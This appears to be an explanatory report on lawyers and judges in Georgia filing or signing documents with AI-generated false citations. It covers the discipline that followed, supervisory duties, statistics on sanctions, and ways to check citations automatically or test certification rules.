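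At oral argument that day, Leslie told the justices that the false citations had not been in her draft. Mosley seems to have objected at least as much to that answer as to the unchecked research. If so, she judged the answer more harshly than the majority did, since Land quoted it without comment.

Mosley told WSB Radio shortly after the hearing that her office was still investigating how the brief "came to be", and that "This is not how my office operates." According to WSB-TV, she determined that AI had been used. She has not published any findings, and she did not tell the justices whether anyone had checked Leslie's briefs in other cases. That omission matters more than the missing details of Leslie's punishment, because Leslie handled appeals for the office and defendants in her other cases have no easy way of knowing whether she used AI in the same way there. Nevada County's prosecutors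 at least said they had audited their past filings.

Mosley had written in a letter that the facts and the law still supported Payne's conviction. "With respect, how would you know?" Payne's lawyer, Andrew Fleischman, said in the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Clayton DA apologizes to chief justice for prosecutor’s use of AI* (2026). "You didn't research any real cases." This is a reasonable response to the letter, in which Mosley defended the conviction without citing any law, but it is unfair to the State's whole argument, which also rests on eyewitnesses and real statutes.

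### The AI policy

Mosley described a change still in progress, writing that her office "is expanding" its internet and social media policies to deal specifically with AI. The Atlanta newspaper, however, reported that the office had already changed its policies, and LaGrua wrote that Mosley was "immediately implementing" new ones. Mosley did not immediately answer the newspaper's questions about what the policy required.

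No copy of the policy had become public by December 5, 2026, so it is unclear whether the office finished it or what it requires. The justices could have ordered Mosley to file it with them, but they didn't. LaGrua relied on the promise, while Land admonished the office without telling it what to change.

The only detailed safeguards on record are in Leslie's affidavit, attached to the supplemental brief from the Clayton County District Attorney's Office. They are promises about her own work and don't bind her colleagues.

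An internet and social media policy is also an odd place for this kind of rule. Such policies usually cover which websites and programs employees may use. A list of approved AI tools would not make anyone check whether a quotation appears in *Manzano*, or stop a prosecutor from copying an old false citation from a colleague's brief. A rule requiring citation checks would address both problems, whatever software the office used.

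### What Rule 5.1 requires of supervisors

Neither opinion mentions Rule 5.1 of the Georgia Rules of Professional Conduct, which covers lawyers who manage or supervise other lawyers. The rule has three main parts.

Managers must make reasonable efforts to have measures in place that give reasonable assurance that the firm's lawyers follow the conduct rules. A lawyer who directly supervises another must make "reasonable efforts to ensure" that the other lawyer follows them, according to Mondaq's *a few words of caution for partners and associates*. A supervisor is responsible for another lawyer's violation only if the supervisor ordered or knowingly approved the conduct, or knew about it in time to limit the harm and failed to act.

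The rule refers to law firms, but the duty it places on managers also applies to government agencies, according to Attorney at Law Magazine's *Am I My Brother's Keeper?*, a guide that isn't specific to Georgia. A district attorney is the obvious person to hold that duty in her office, but the duty of direct supervision may belong to someone else, such as a chief assistant or the head of an appeals unit. Nobody has publicly identified Leslie's direct supervisor.

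There is no public evidence that Mosley knew about the false citations before the hearing, so she has a good defense under the last part of the rule. Once she saw the exchange with Chief Justice Peterson, she had to respond. Within nine days, her office filed a correction and she disciplined Leslie.

It is harder to judge what the office had in place beforehand. By the time Leslie filed her first brief in May 2025, American judges had been penalising lawyers for AI-invented cases for about two years. The State Bar's AI committee reported in June, and at the end of that month the Court of Appeals decided *Shahid v. Esaam*, about a divorce order containing invented cases. Leslie filed two more trial-court briefs, the proposed order and the appellate brief after that. A manager who had done nothing about AI by August would have trouble calling that reasonable. But Mosley may have given training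 or instructions that Leslie ignored, which could satisfy Rule 5.1 because it requires only reasonable efforts.

A prosecutor's office could meet the duty without much expense. A ban on AI would be hard to enforce because the standard legal research services now include it, as Pete Skandalakis, who heads the Prosecuting Attorneys' Council of Georgia, told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution in May. He said the council encourages prosecutors to be careful with AI but doesn't advise against using it, and that the council would expand its training on appellate writing.

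The most useful step would be to have someone other than the author look up every citation before a brief leaves the office. A paralegal could do this, and it would have caught *Harbuck* and the other nonexistent cases. A lawyer would then have to read the opinions on any disputed point, such as whether a general instruction on justification could replace one on citizen's arrest. Leslie's three invented quotations were on that point. Reading every case in every routine filing may be too much for a busy office, but a proposed order in a murder case should get a full check because a judge may adopt it as her own ruling.

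Supervision also has to cover old work. When an office finds one false citation, it should search its templates and the same lawyer's other filings for more, and correct any affected filings that are still before a court.

Georgia already expects something similar for staff who aren't lawyers. A comment in *Ga. R. Prof. Cond. 5.3* requires managers to make reasonable efforts to set up internal policies for supervising these staff, and under another passage that supervision should allow for their lack of legal training. It would be strange for an office to supervise a chatbot's research less closely than a paralegal's.

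### The New Orleans city attorneys

In New Orleans, a federal judge punished the supervisor more heavily than the lawyer who had used AI. Assistant City Attorney Jalen Harris used ChatGPT for a January 2026 motion in a civil rights lawsuit against the city, its former mayor and its police department. The motion contained nine invented citations, according to the ABA Journal's *2 government attorneys resign over use of fake AI citations*. Harris, who did not read the cases ChatGPT gave him, said he had started with Westlaw and switched to save time.

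Harris's supervisor, Deputy City Attorney James Roquemore, reviewed the motion before the city filed it but didn't question the citations' strange formatting. Judge Carl Barbier fined Harris $250 and Roquemore $1,000. Roquemore's fine was larger because, as the supervisor, he had more responsibility. Both men then resigned, though it is unclear whether the city asked them to.

Roquemore had read the faulty motion himself, and there is no evidence that Mosley read Leslie's briefs, so the comparison doesn't show that Mosley should have paid a fine or resigned. But if courts punish only supervisors who review a filing badly, they give supervisors a reason not to review filings. Rule 5.1 addresses this by making failure to take reasonable precautions a violation in itself.

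The resignations were more drastic than Leslie's performance plan but not necessarily more effective, because after a careless lawyer leaves, the office still needs someone to check the next lawyer's citations.

### What the State Bar can still do

Mosley's grievance puts Leslie's conduct before the State Bar. Under the State Bar of Georgia's *disciplinary process*, a member of the disciplinary board investigates, and the board decides whether there is probable cause to believe the lawyer broke the rules. The board's work begins with a notice listing the rules involved, and the lawyer then has 30 days to send a sworn response.

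The choice of rules could matter a great deal to Leslie. Her own affidavit would be almost enough to support a charge of incompetence. Rule 3.3, which LaGrua cited, forbids a lawyer from knowingly making a false statement to a court, so the investigator would have to determine what Leslie knew when she answered Peterson. Leslie has never publicly explained that answer. By citing this rule, LaGrua was harsher on Leslie than the majority was, although she was gentler on Mosley.

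No public discipline by the State Bar had come to light as of December 5, 2026, more than eight months after Mosley disclosed the grievance. This doesn't mean the State Bar dismissed it, because the investigation may still be under way, and the *Georgia Rules of Professional Conduct* provide for confidential reprimands and letters of formal admonition.

Georgia has a separate commission that regulates prosecutors' conduct, the Prosecuting Attorneys Qualifications Commission. Its *PAQC RULES March 2024* (2024) draw partly on the American Bar Association's standards for prosecutors, which describe a prosecutor's duty of candour as heightened. Land's footnote left other disciplinary bodies and "any other entity" free to act, which would include this commission. No outlet has reported that the commission has taken up Mosley's conduct.

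### Whether the judge should answer too

Judge Scott signed an edited version of Leslie's draft that still contained false citations. The only consequence for her was that the justices cancelled the order and told the trial court to write the next one itself. Land more generally encouraged trial judges to review proposed orders carefully, but he did not announce a rule requiring it.

This is hard to reconcile with Peterson's view that false citations do little harm if judges read the cases. If judges are the main safeguard, a judge who doesn't check the citations has failed in an important duty. Lawyers must ensure their own filings are accurate, but only the judge can turn a draft into a ruling, and Payne lost her motion because Scott signed the draft.

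There are also good reasons not to treat Scott like Leslie. Judges have to rely on lawyers to some extent, and Leslie, as an officer of the court, had a duty to give Scott accurate law. Fleischman received the same draft and raised no objection. Leslie also wronged the judge, because her answer at oral argument implied that the false citations had come from Scott's chambers.

The justices probably also had an institutional reason not to judge Scott's conduct in Payne's appeal, since they would make the final decision if she faced formal charges before the state's Judicial Qualifications Commission. Under the *Rules of the Judicial Qualifications Commission of Georgia* (2023), the commission's director screens a complaint against a judge and makes preliminary inquiries, and an investigative panel decides whether to open a full investigation and file formal charges. A separate panel hears the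 charges and recommends a result to the Georgia Supreme Court.

The commission could act without a complaint from Payne or her lawyers. Its rules define a complaint as information "in any form from any source" that suggests misconduct, so the director could start with the published opinion. But a finding of misconduct seems unlikely on the known facts. Judicial discipline bodies generally leave legal mistakes to appeals courts, and nobody has shown that Scott knew about the false citations or routinely signed drafts without checking them. A pattern of unchecked orders would make a much stronger case for discipline than this one order.

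The commission could also handle the matter privately, since its rules allow a confidential agreement under which a judge undergoes training or takes another corrective step. This would suit a judge who needed to learn how to check AI-assisted drafts.

No formal charges against Scott had come to light by December 5, 2026. The Georgia Judicial Qualifications Commission publishes formal charges on its website, and its list of news items in August did not mention her. Complaints are confidential while they are pending, according to the commission's *complaint form*. The commentary in the commission's *R. Judi. Qual. Commi. Ga. 11* states that the commission does not release information about dismissed complaints either, although the judge may choose to. The absence of public charges is therefore not evidence that the commission cleared Scott or that anyone complained.

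## Whether sanctions and certification reduce false citations

Courts punish lawyers for false citations partly so that other lawyers will check theirs, and certification rules are meant to prompt the same check before filing. It is hard to tell how well either works, because most of the public evidence consists of false citations that a court noticed, and in those cases any deterrent had already failed.

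### What the public counts show

Most published figures come from a database that Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, started in April 2025. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that he had identified 2,334 cases worldwide by late November 2026. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* says he counts decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, plus some in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. He doesn't try to count false citations that no court wrote about.

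A rising count can therefore mean that more people are using AI, that judges and opposing lawyers are checking more, or that AI tools are making more errors. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reports a count of 712 decisions at the end of 2025, about 90 percent of them from that year. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit (2026), the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, wrote that the problem "shows no sign of abating" despite news stories, training and appeals from judges.

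The number of cases then began to fall. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the first weeks of the fourth. He told Robert that the decline was largely due to better models and tools, and that he doesn't consider hallucinations a major problem. If he is right about the cause, sanctions account for little of the decline.

The decline may be smaller than it looks, because many decisions reach the database late. Subtracting the 2026 figures from the latest total leaves about 940 decisions from earlier years, so Charlotin must have added roughly 230 older ones after Bloomberg Law reported 712. Late additions could raise the third-quarter figure by the 23 percent needed to match the first quarter's. At the current pace, the fourth quarter would end with about 200 decisions, a much steeper drop, but the newest decisions are also the most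 likely to be missing.

Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, analysed a copy of the database from October 12, 2026. Of 1,492 American entries, 885 (59 percent) involved people without lawyers and 587 (39 percent) involved lawyers. Prosecutors can't be cleanly separated from other lawyers, because the lawyers' group includes government lawyers and a few prosecutors are among the 20 or so entries outside both groups. The database therefore can't show whether prosecutors file false citations more or less often than other lawyers.

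Ropes & Gray's tracker lists eight federal decisions from Georgia between October 2023 and December 2025 about citations to apparently nonexistent cases. Seven involved people without lawyers. The list omits the *Shahid* divorce case and at least one federal sanction.

Comparing cases involving lawyers with the rest is a rough test of deterrence. People without lawyers have no license to lose, and New York judges have not been imposing large fines on them, according to Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026). If professional discipline were behind the decline, cases involving lawyers should be falling faster than the rest. But American entries involving lawyers rose from 207 in 2025 to 361 in the first nine and a half months of 2026, by Vaquill's count. Those totals could hide a recent fall, so a quarterly comparison of the two groups would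 be more useful. Anyone could make one from Charlotin's publicly downloadable data.

Penalties are also often mild. Only 116 of the 587 entries involving American lawyers record a professional sanction. Among the 158 entries with a dollar figure above $1, the median was $3,000, and some of that money was for the other side's legal fees. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes a bankruptcy dispute in which a federal appeals court only reminded a lawyer to be careful, although a dissenting judge found "an astonishing number" of false citations and wanted sanctions. In Alabama, Judge Anna Manasco thought reprimands and modest fines were not enough and removed three lawyers from a case, according to ABA Journal's *5 hallucinated cases lead federal judge to kick 3 Butler Snow lawyers*.

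### What happened after Georgia judges punished lawyers

Two federal judges in Georgia sanctioned lawyers over false citations during the months when Leslie was filing hers. Brian Braddy, an Atlanta lawyer, cited nine nonexistent cases in an April 7, 2025, filing in a client's suit against an insurer, according to the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Georgia in *Jackson v. Auto-Owners Insurance Company* (2025). Braddy said that the filing was an AI draft meant only as a framework, and that his understaffed firm had sent it by mistake. Judge Louis Sands fined him $1,000 and ordered him to take a course on AI, pay the insurer's costs of almost $6,500, and send the order to the chief judge of every federal district court in Georgia.

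Loletha Hale practises in Jonesboro, the seat of Clayton County, and represents four women suing the comedian Katt Williams. She admitted filing an AI-generated brief with false citations and said it was the wrong version of a document her daughter had prepared. *Judge Scolds Atty In Katt Williams Case For 'AI Hallucinations'* (Caulder, 2025) reported on August 27 that Judge William Ray had warned her she could face "serious discipline". The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AI use in Georgia courts brings harsh consequences* (2025) reported that Hale's later filings in the case also contained false citations. If she made any of those filings after the warning, the threat of discipline did not stop her from filing more false citations.

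After a hearing on September 29, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia described in *Boston et al. v. Williams* (2025), Ray ordered Hale to tell judges and clients for the next five years that she had relied on false authority. The order both punishes Hale and warns the people best placed to check her work.

| Date in 2025 | Courts' responses to other Georgia lawyers | Leslie's filings with false citations |
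|---|---|---|
| May 2 | | First trial-court brief |
| June 30 | $2,500 penalty in *Shahid* | |
| July 14 | Braddy's fine | |
| August | Ray's warning to Hale | Two more briefs and the proposed order |
| October 28 | Hale's five-year disclosure order | |
| December 16 | | Brief in the Georgia Supreme Court |

Leslie emailed her proposed order to Judge Scott the day after Caulder's report on Hale, a lawyer from Leslie's county. She filed the appellate brief seven weeks after Hale was sanctioned. It is unclear whether Leslie knew about either case, and the sanction could not have deterred her if she hadn't heard of it.

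These cases can't show how well sanctions work in general. Courts would have had no reason to write about it if Braddy has checked every citation since July 2025, or if other lawyers started checking theirs after reading about him. Braddy and Hale also differed in what they did and how they explained it, so comparing their later conduct wouldn't show which penalty worked better.

It is too early to judge the effect of Leslie's suspension. EDRM's *Trial Court's Order Contained Hallucinated Mistake* (2026) reports that on June 10, 2026, the Georgia Court of Appeals found at least one hallucinated case in a trial judge's order that the plaintiffs' lawyer had drafted. The judges cited the Payne decision and called it "regrettable" that the trial court had missed the errors. After *Shahid* and Payne's case, this was at least the third such order in Georgia. The trial judge almost certainly signed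 it before the justices suspended Leslie, which was only five weeks before the appeals court ruled. Mealey's *Judge Imposes $8,000 Sanction Against Attorney For Use Of AI* (2026) reports that in September a federal judge in Georgia fined another lawyer $8,000 over fake and misstated authorities. The lawyer had at first denied using AI.

Some people keep citing false authority even after a direct warning. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that federal courts in Georgia dismissed the cases of two people without lawyers partly because they kept doing so. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an Alabama lawyer who promised that his error wouldn't happen again and then cited "nonexistent cases at the end of the very next sentence".

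Sanctions may have more influence on what lawyers do after a court has found the error. According to Vaquill, the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming. In June 2026 the federal appeals court for the western states suspended two lawyers from practicing before it for six months, the same length as Leslie's minimum suspension. That court also indicated that earlier candour might have reduced the penalty. These opinions give lawyers a good reason to confess early, which could spare a defendant months of delay.

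### What experiments suggest

Laboratory studies have tested simpler versions of both approaches. According to Scientific American, researchers at Boston University warned students that ChatGPT often summarises academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex mathematics, then had them use it for both kinds of task. Students warned about sources were significantly more likely to check the summaries, but the warning about mathematics had no significant effect. Some students said they already trusted the chatbot's mathematics, and some said the time limit kept them from checking.

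A certification works partly as a warning, so these results give some support to naming quotations separately, as Judge Harrison's form does. The time limit resembles Leslie's situation more closely than the mathematics does, because lawyers also work to deadlines.

In another experiment, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School gave people cash for correct answers and told them after each question whether they were right. Both measures made participants less likely to follow faulty AI advice, but neither eliminated the problem. Lawyers get much less feedback, and Leslie apparently got none for ten months.

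Participants in these studies were not lawyers who could lose a license, so the effects may not be the same size for lawyers. Lawyers can also ignore certification rules, a weakness that laboratory studies can't reproduce. In one case that Ropes & Gray summarised, lawyers who had used ChatGPT filed false citations and left out the AI certification that the court required. The rule gave the judge another reason to punish them but didn't prevent the errors. The Fifth Circuit considered a circuit-wide certification rule and decided against it, according to Vaquill.

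### How often AI tools get the law wrong

If Charlotin is right that better tools explain most of the decline, error rates matter more than penalties. The best-known error rates are already old, because they come from tests of products available in 2024. In a 2025 article, Magesh and colleagues found that legal research tools hallucinated 17 to 33 percent of the time despite searching a legal database first, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). The researchers asked just over 200 questions and counted an answer as a hallucination if it misstated the law or cited a source that did not support it, so the rates don't show how often the tools cited nonexistent cases.

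In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI gave ChatGPT 80 percent on a legal research test, against 71 percent for human lawyers, according to DK Law's *AI Is Killing Court Cases Across America*. An answer can lose marks for many reasons besides false citations, so the score doesn't mean that a fifth of ChatGPT's citations were false. Models have improved greatly since both tests, so neither result is a good estimate of how often a lawyer would encounter a false citation in December 2026.

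Court records can't show how often each AI tool produces false citations. By Vaquill's count, only 117 of the 587 entries involving American lawyers name the tool. About 57 of those mention ChatGPT or a related model, and 30 to 40 name a product sold to lawyers. Calculating error rates would also require knowing how many lawyers use each product.

Better tools probably reduce nonexistent citations faster than misattributed ones. Software can prevent a nonexistent citation by looking up the case and omitting it if no record is found. Preventing a misattributed citation requires correctly interpreting both the court's decision and the lawyer's claim. Newer models are much better at this too, but no equally simple test can confirm the result. In February 2026, the Fifth Circuit observed that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or statements of law (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless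 Struggle*).

Charlotin's database can't confirm whether AI errors are shifting from nonexistent cases to misattributed ones, because it captures few misattributed citations on their own. Among 50 consecutive entries that Charlotin dated between November 4 and 17, 2025, 39 involved something fabricated and only two involved misrepresented law alone. Courts have an obvious reason to suspect AI when a case doesn't exist, but when a real case doesn't support the point, the lawyer may have misread it, a mistake lawyers made long before chatbots. If the shift is happening, Charlotin's count could fall while judges continue to receive filings that misstate the law.

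Lawyers can remove the signs of a fabrication without correcting the law. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who removed the quotation marks around fabricated quotations in a brief but left the false statements of law in place. A judge who checked only for invented quotations would have found nothing wrong with the corrected version.

### What software can check

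An automated citation checker finds each citation in a document, looks up the volume and page in a database of court decisions, and compares the case name and year with the entry there. If the document quotes the case, the checker can also search the opinion for the quoted words. The nonprofit Free Law Project offers free tools for checking AI's work against court records, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026). Charlotin has also built a checker.

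| False citation in Payne's case | Does the case exist? | Does the quotation match? | What a reader still has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Harbuck*, a nonexistent case | No | Nothing to compare | Find real authority or drop the point |
| *Manzano*, a real case with an invented quotation | Yes | No | Remove the quotation and see whether the opinion supports the point |
| *Hamm*, a real case cited for the wrong point | Yes | No quotation at issue | Read the opinion and compare it with the claim |

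According to Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents*, a misattributed case like *Hamm* also passes KeyCite, a Westlaw service that shows how later courts have treated a decision, and a quick skim may confirm that it concerns the right area of law. A second AI model can read the opinion and flag a poor match, which would help a busy office decide what to read first. But whether the case supports the brief's argument is often a matter of interpretation, and the lawyer who signs the brief still has to decide.

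Even the simple checks can go wrong. A database may lack an unpublished decision, and a legitimate quotation may fail to match because the lawyer shortened it. False citations now appear in genuine opinions too, because judges quote them when criticising lawyers. Anyone who searches for *Harbuck v. State* may find the March 20 order about Leslie's filings, so a checker has to look for the decision itself, not just a mention of it. Some published opinions carry an editor's note warning that they cite cases that don't exist.

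A bigger danger is that lawyers assume their citations have already been checked. A lawyer for the insurer State Farm wrongly believed that her AI platform was connected to her firm's Westlaw subscription and checked its own citations, according to Brinsa's *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers*. Nonexistent authorities appeared in eight filings. Marketing may encourage such mistakes. Charlotin found that most of the main legal technology companies had overstated how well their products avoid hallucinations and later backtracked, at least implicitly, according to beSpacific's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026).

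Courts could run the software themselves, with a clerk checking every proposed order before the judge sees it. A lawyer who cited a nonexistent case would then almost certainly be caught, and that might deter careless lawyers better than a rare large penalty. The checks would also protect defendants like Payne, even if they didn't deter any lawyers.

### How to test certification

Oliver Roberts has proposed requiring courts to report AI-related sanctions to a central office, according to Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026). The resulting count would help a little by filling gaps in Charlotin's database, but it would still miss false citations that nobody noticed.

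To find out whether certification reduces false citations, researchers would have to check the filings directly. They could randomly sample filings submitted to judges who require certification and to judges who don't, look up every citation, and record the share of filings with a nonexistent case, an invented quotation or a misattributed case. Counting court decisions about false citations instead could make an effective rule seem to fail, because a judge who requires certification may also look harder for violations and write about more of them.

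Fulton County would be a good place to start studying certification, because Judge Schwall and two colleagues require it and other judges in the same court can serve as the comparison group. Researchers could measure how the error rate changed in each courtroom after its rule took effect, then subtract the change over the same period in courtrooms without a rule. That would remove most of the effect of better AI models, which should reduce errors in every courtroom.

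If 2 percent of filings contained a false citation and certification cut this to 1 percent, the study would need roughly 2,300 filings from each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, even with a simple comparison. Automated checkers could do much of the checking for nonexistent cases and quotations, but people would have to read the opinions to find misattributed ones.

The main difficulty is that judges choose whether to adopt a rule. Those who do may have seen more false citations than their colleagues, or may already have a reputation for checking, and either could affect the results. Random assignment of cases would make the filings more comparable, but the judges would still differ. The same lawyers also appear before judges with and without a rule. If certifying briefs for Schwall leads them to check citations for every judge, the study would underestimate how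 much his rule had helped.
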